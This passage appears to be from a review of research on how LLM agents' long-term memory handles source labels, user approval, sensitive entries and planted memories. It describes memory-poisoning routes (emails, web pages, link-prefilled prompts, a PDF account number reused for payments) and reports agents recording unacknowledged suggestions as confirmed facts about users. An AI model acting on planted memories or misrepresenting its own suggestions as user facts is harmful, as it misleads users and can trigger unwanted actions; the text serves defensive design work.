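Memories that come from the agent itself also need a source label. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents, one of them Hermes, stored after making suggestions that the user never acknowledged. Of the suggestions they stored, the agents recorded 86–100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. If an agent suggests Redis Streams and the programmer doesn't reply, the agent shouldn't save "This project uses Redis Streams" without asking.

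A system can also lose a source label when it combines entries. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the label in a record that the model cannot edit, and giving a summary of mixed sources the trust level of its least trusted source. This would suit background synthesis, which might otherwise merge a user's statement with a stranger's email and make both look like the user's words.

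*Utility Under Attack* (2026) cautions that a trust label describes how information arrived, not whether it is true. Text that a link pre-fills in a prompt could therefore get the trusted label meant for the user's own words. A correctly labelled memory can also be misleadingly worded. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact.

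Rejecting all outside content would lose useful information, such as a flight date in an airline's email. If one in ten entries from such emails were bad, silent saving would be worth −0.20 in the illustration, and asking would be worth 0.72. Asking is therefore a good choice for moderately trusted sources, but it is usually better to drop entries about the user that come from unknown web pages.

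### Sensitive information and Attribution Shield

A user may not want an entry even if it is accurate. The categories that Xu and colleagues identified include job searches, workplace conflict and break-ups. To cover these cases, "bad" entries in the illustration have to include unwanted ones as well as false ones, and L has to include embarrassment or exposure.

*Before Bringing It Up* suggests handling memories according to their sensitivity and any standing agreement with the user. None of its interviewees objected to being asked, but the paper cautions that this doesn't mean they wanted to be asked before every use. It also recommends that permission questions not reveal the private information. This is sensible on a shared screen, but it conflicts with showing users the exact text, which they need to spot a planted memory. An assistant could first mention only that a health entry is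 waiting for review, then show the full wording when the user opens it.

Alongside their audit, Dash and colleagues propose a tool called Attribution Shield. Before the user sends a message, it warns that ChatGPT could infer something sensitive and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers built two versions of the rewording tool and tested them on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged 94.4% of the first version's rewordings and all of the second's to be less personal than the originals. The researchers judged that 87% of the first version's rewordings and 91% of the second's still got a useful answer.

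The test did not check whether ChatGPT stored less after receiving the reworded messages. ChatGPT might still save something, as it did after the reporter's request for a meal plan without lentils. In other questions, such as the one from the woman who thought she might have diabetes, the personal details are essential.

Attribution Shield could also interrupt users often. To prepare its training data, the researchers had GPT-4o check 22,971 messages for personal data and reword any that contained it. GPT-4o reworded at least 12,784, more than half. ChatGPT saved only 2,050 memories from the same messages, so warning users at every suggested rewording would interrupt them about six times as often as asking them to approve every memory.

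The user decides whether to accept each rewording, but the warning appears only for what the designers defined as personal data. The tool also can't stop planted memories, because it checks only what the user types.

### Rules based on what can be undone

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends always asking before irreversible actions and generally not before reversible ones. It also suggests considering whether the action affects other people, what it costs, whether it is new, and how confident the agent is. By this standard, most single memory writes don't need approval, because the user can delete the entry later. Erasing the whole memory does need approval, and Rehberger also recommended that applications always confirm it with the user.

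However, deleting an entry doesn't undo a payment the agent has already made because of it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* therefore proposes checking entries before the agent acts on them. An agent may store a supplier's account number from a PDF, but it needs the user's confirmation before relying on it for a payment. That confirmation applies only to a specific user, target, type of risk and scope, so approving one supplier's account doesn't authorise payments to another.

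A check before the action lowers L, which makes silent saving more attractive. If L fell from 20 to 5 in the first row of the table, silent saving would be worth 1.65, compared with 1.16 for asking about the entry. The user would also see the question while the invoice is on the screen, when it is easier to understand why the account number matters.

Many planted memories never lead to an action that developers have classified as risky. A false preference for a supplier can influence dozens of recommendations without triggering a payment check. By the time the agent asks whether to place an order, the user may have compared only the options the agent selected.

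### Limiting the number of questions

An assistant could also be limited to a fixed number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight language models and simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. They calculated each question's burden on the user's attention, which was higher if the question was hard to read or the agent could have found the answer itself. Limiting agents to one to three questions per task reduced this burden by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions.

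When agents also checked each proposed question against the user's earlier answers, the demand on the user's attention fell by another 13%. A memory system could use the same check to avoid asking again about an entry the user has already rejected. With a weekly limit on questions, it could ask about the entries where the expected gain, pdL − (1 − p)fB − c, is largest. But the experiment used simulated customers, who don't get tired, so it can't show whether a limit would keep real users attentive.

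An agent can also ask less often by predicting the user's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict whether people would let an agent use their data. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident, so an agent could ask only when the model is unsure. A memory system trained on hurried approvals, however, could learn to predict that the user will approve almost anything.

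The best evidence from real users comes from *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared three coding assistants in an experiment with 132 people who each worked for about two hours. One assistant saved memories automatically, one used a shared text file, and MemoSync asked for approval before every change to long-term memory. MemoSync users scored 59.8% on the programming tasks, compared with 47.7% for automatic memory and 51.1% for the text file. They reviewed and edited far more, but didn't report a heavier workload.

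Approval may not have caused the improvement, because MemoSync also showed users which memories the agent was using and checked afterwards whether it had followed them. The researchers didn't measure how many false entries people rejected, so d remains unknown. Two hours is also too short to show whether people would keep reading the questions for months.

Nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, and some wanted fewer questions about simple instructions and clear preferences. One thought it should save a stated preference for camelCase, a style of naming variables, without asking. The researchers suggest that future systems estimate the impact of a change and ask only when necessary.

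An agent can reasonably save a preference like camelCase without asking, because it is hard to misword and easy to correct. But "I'm off dairy this month" is just as explicit, and the agent in the breakfast example still turned it into a permanent rule. It could have avoided the mistake without asking by storing the user's exact sentence with the date.
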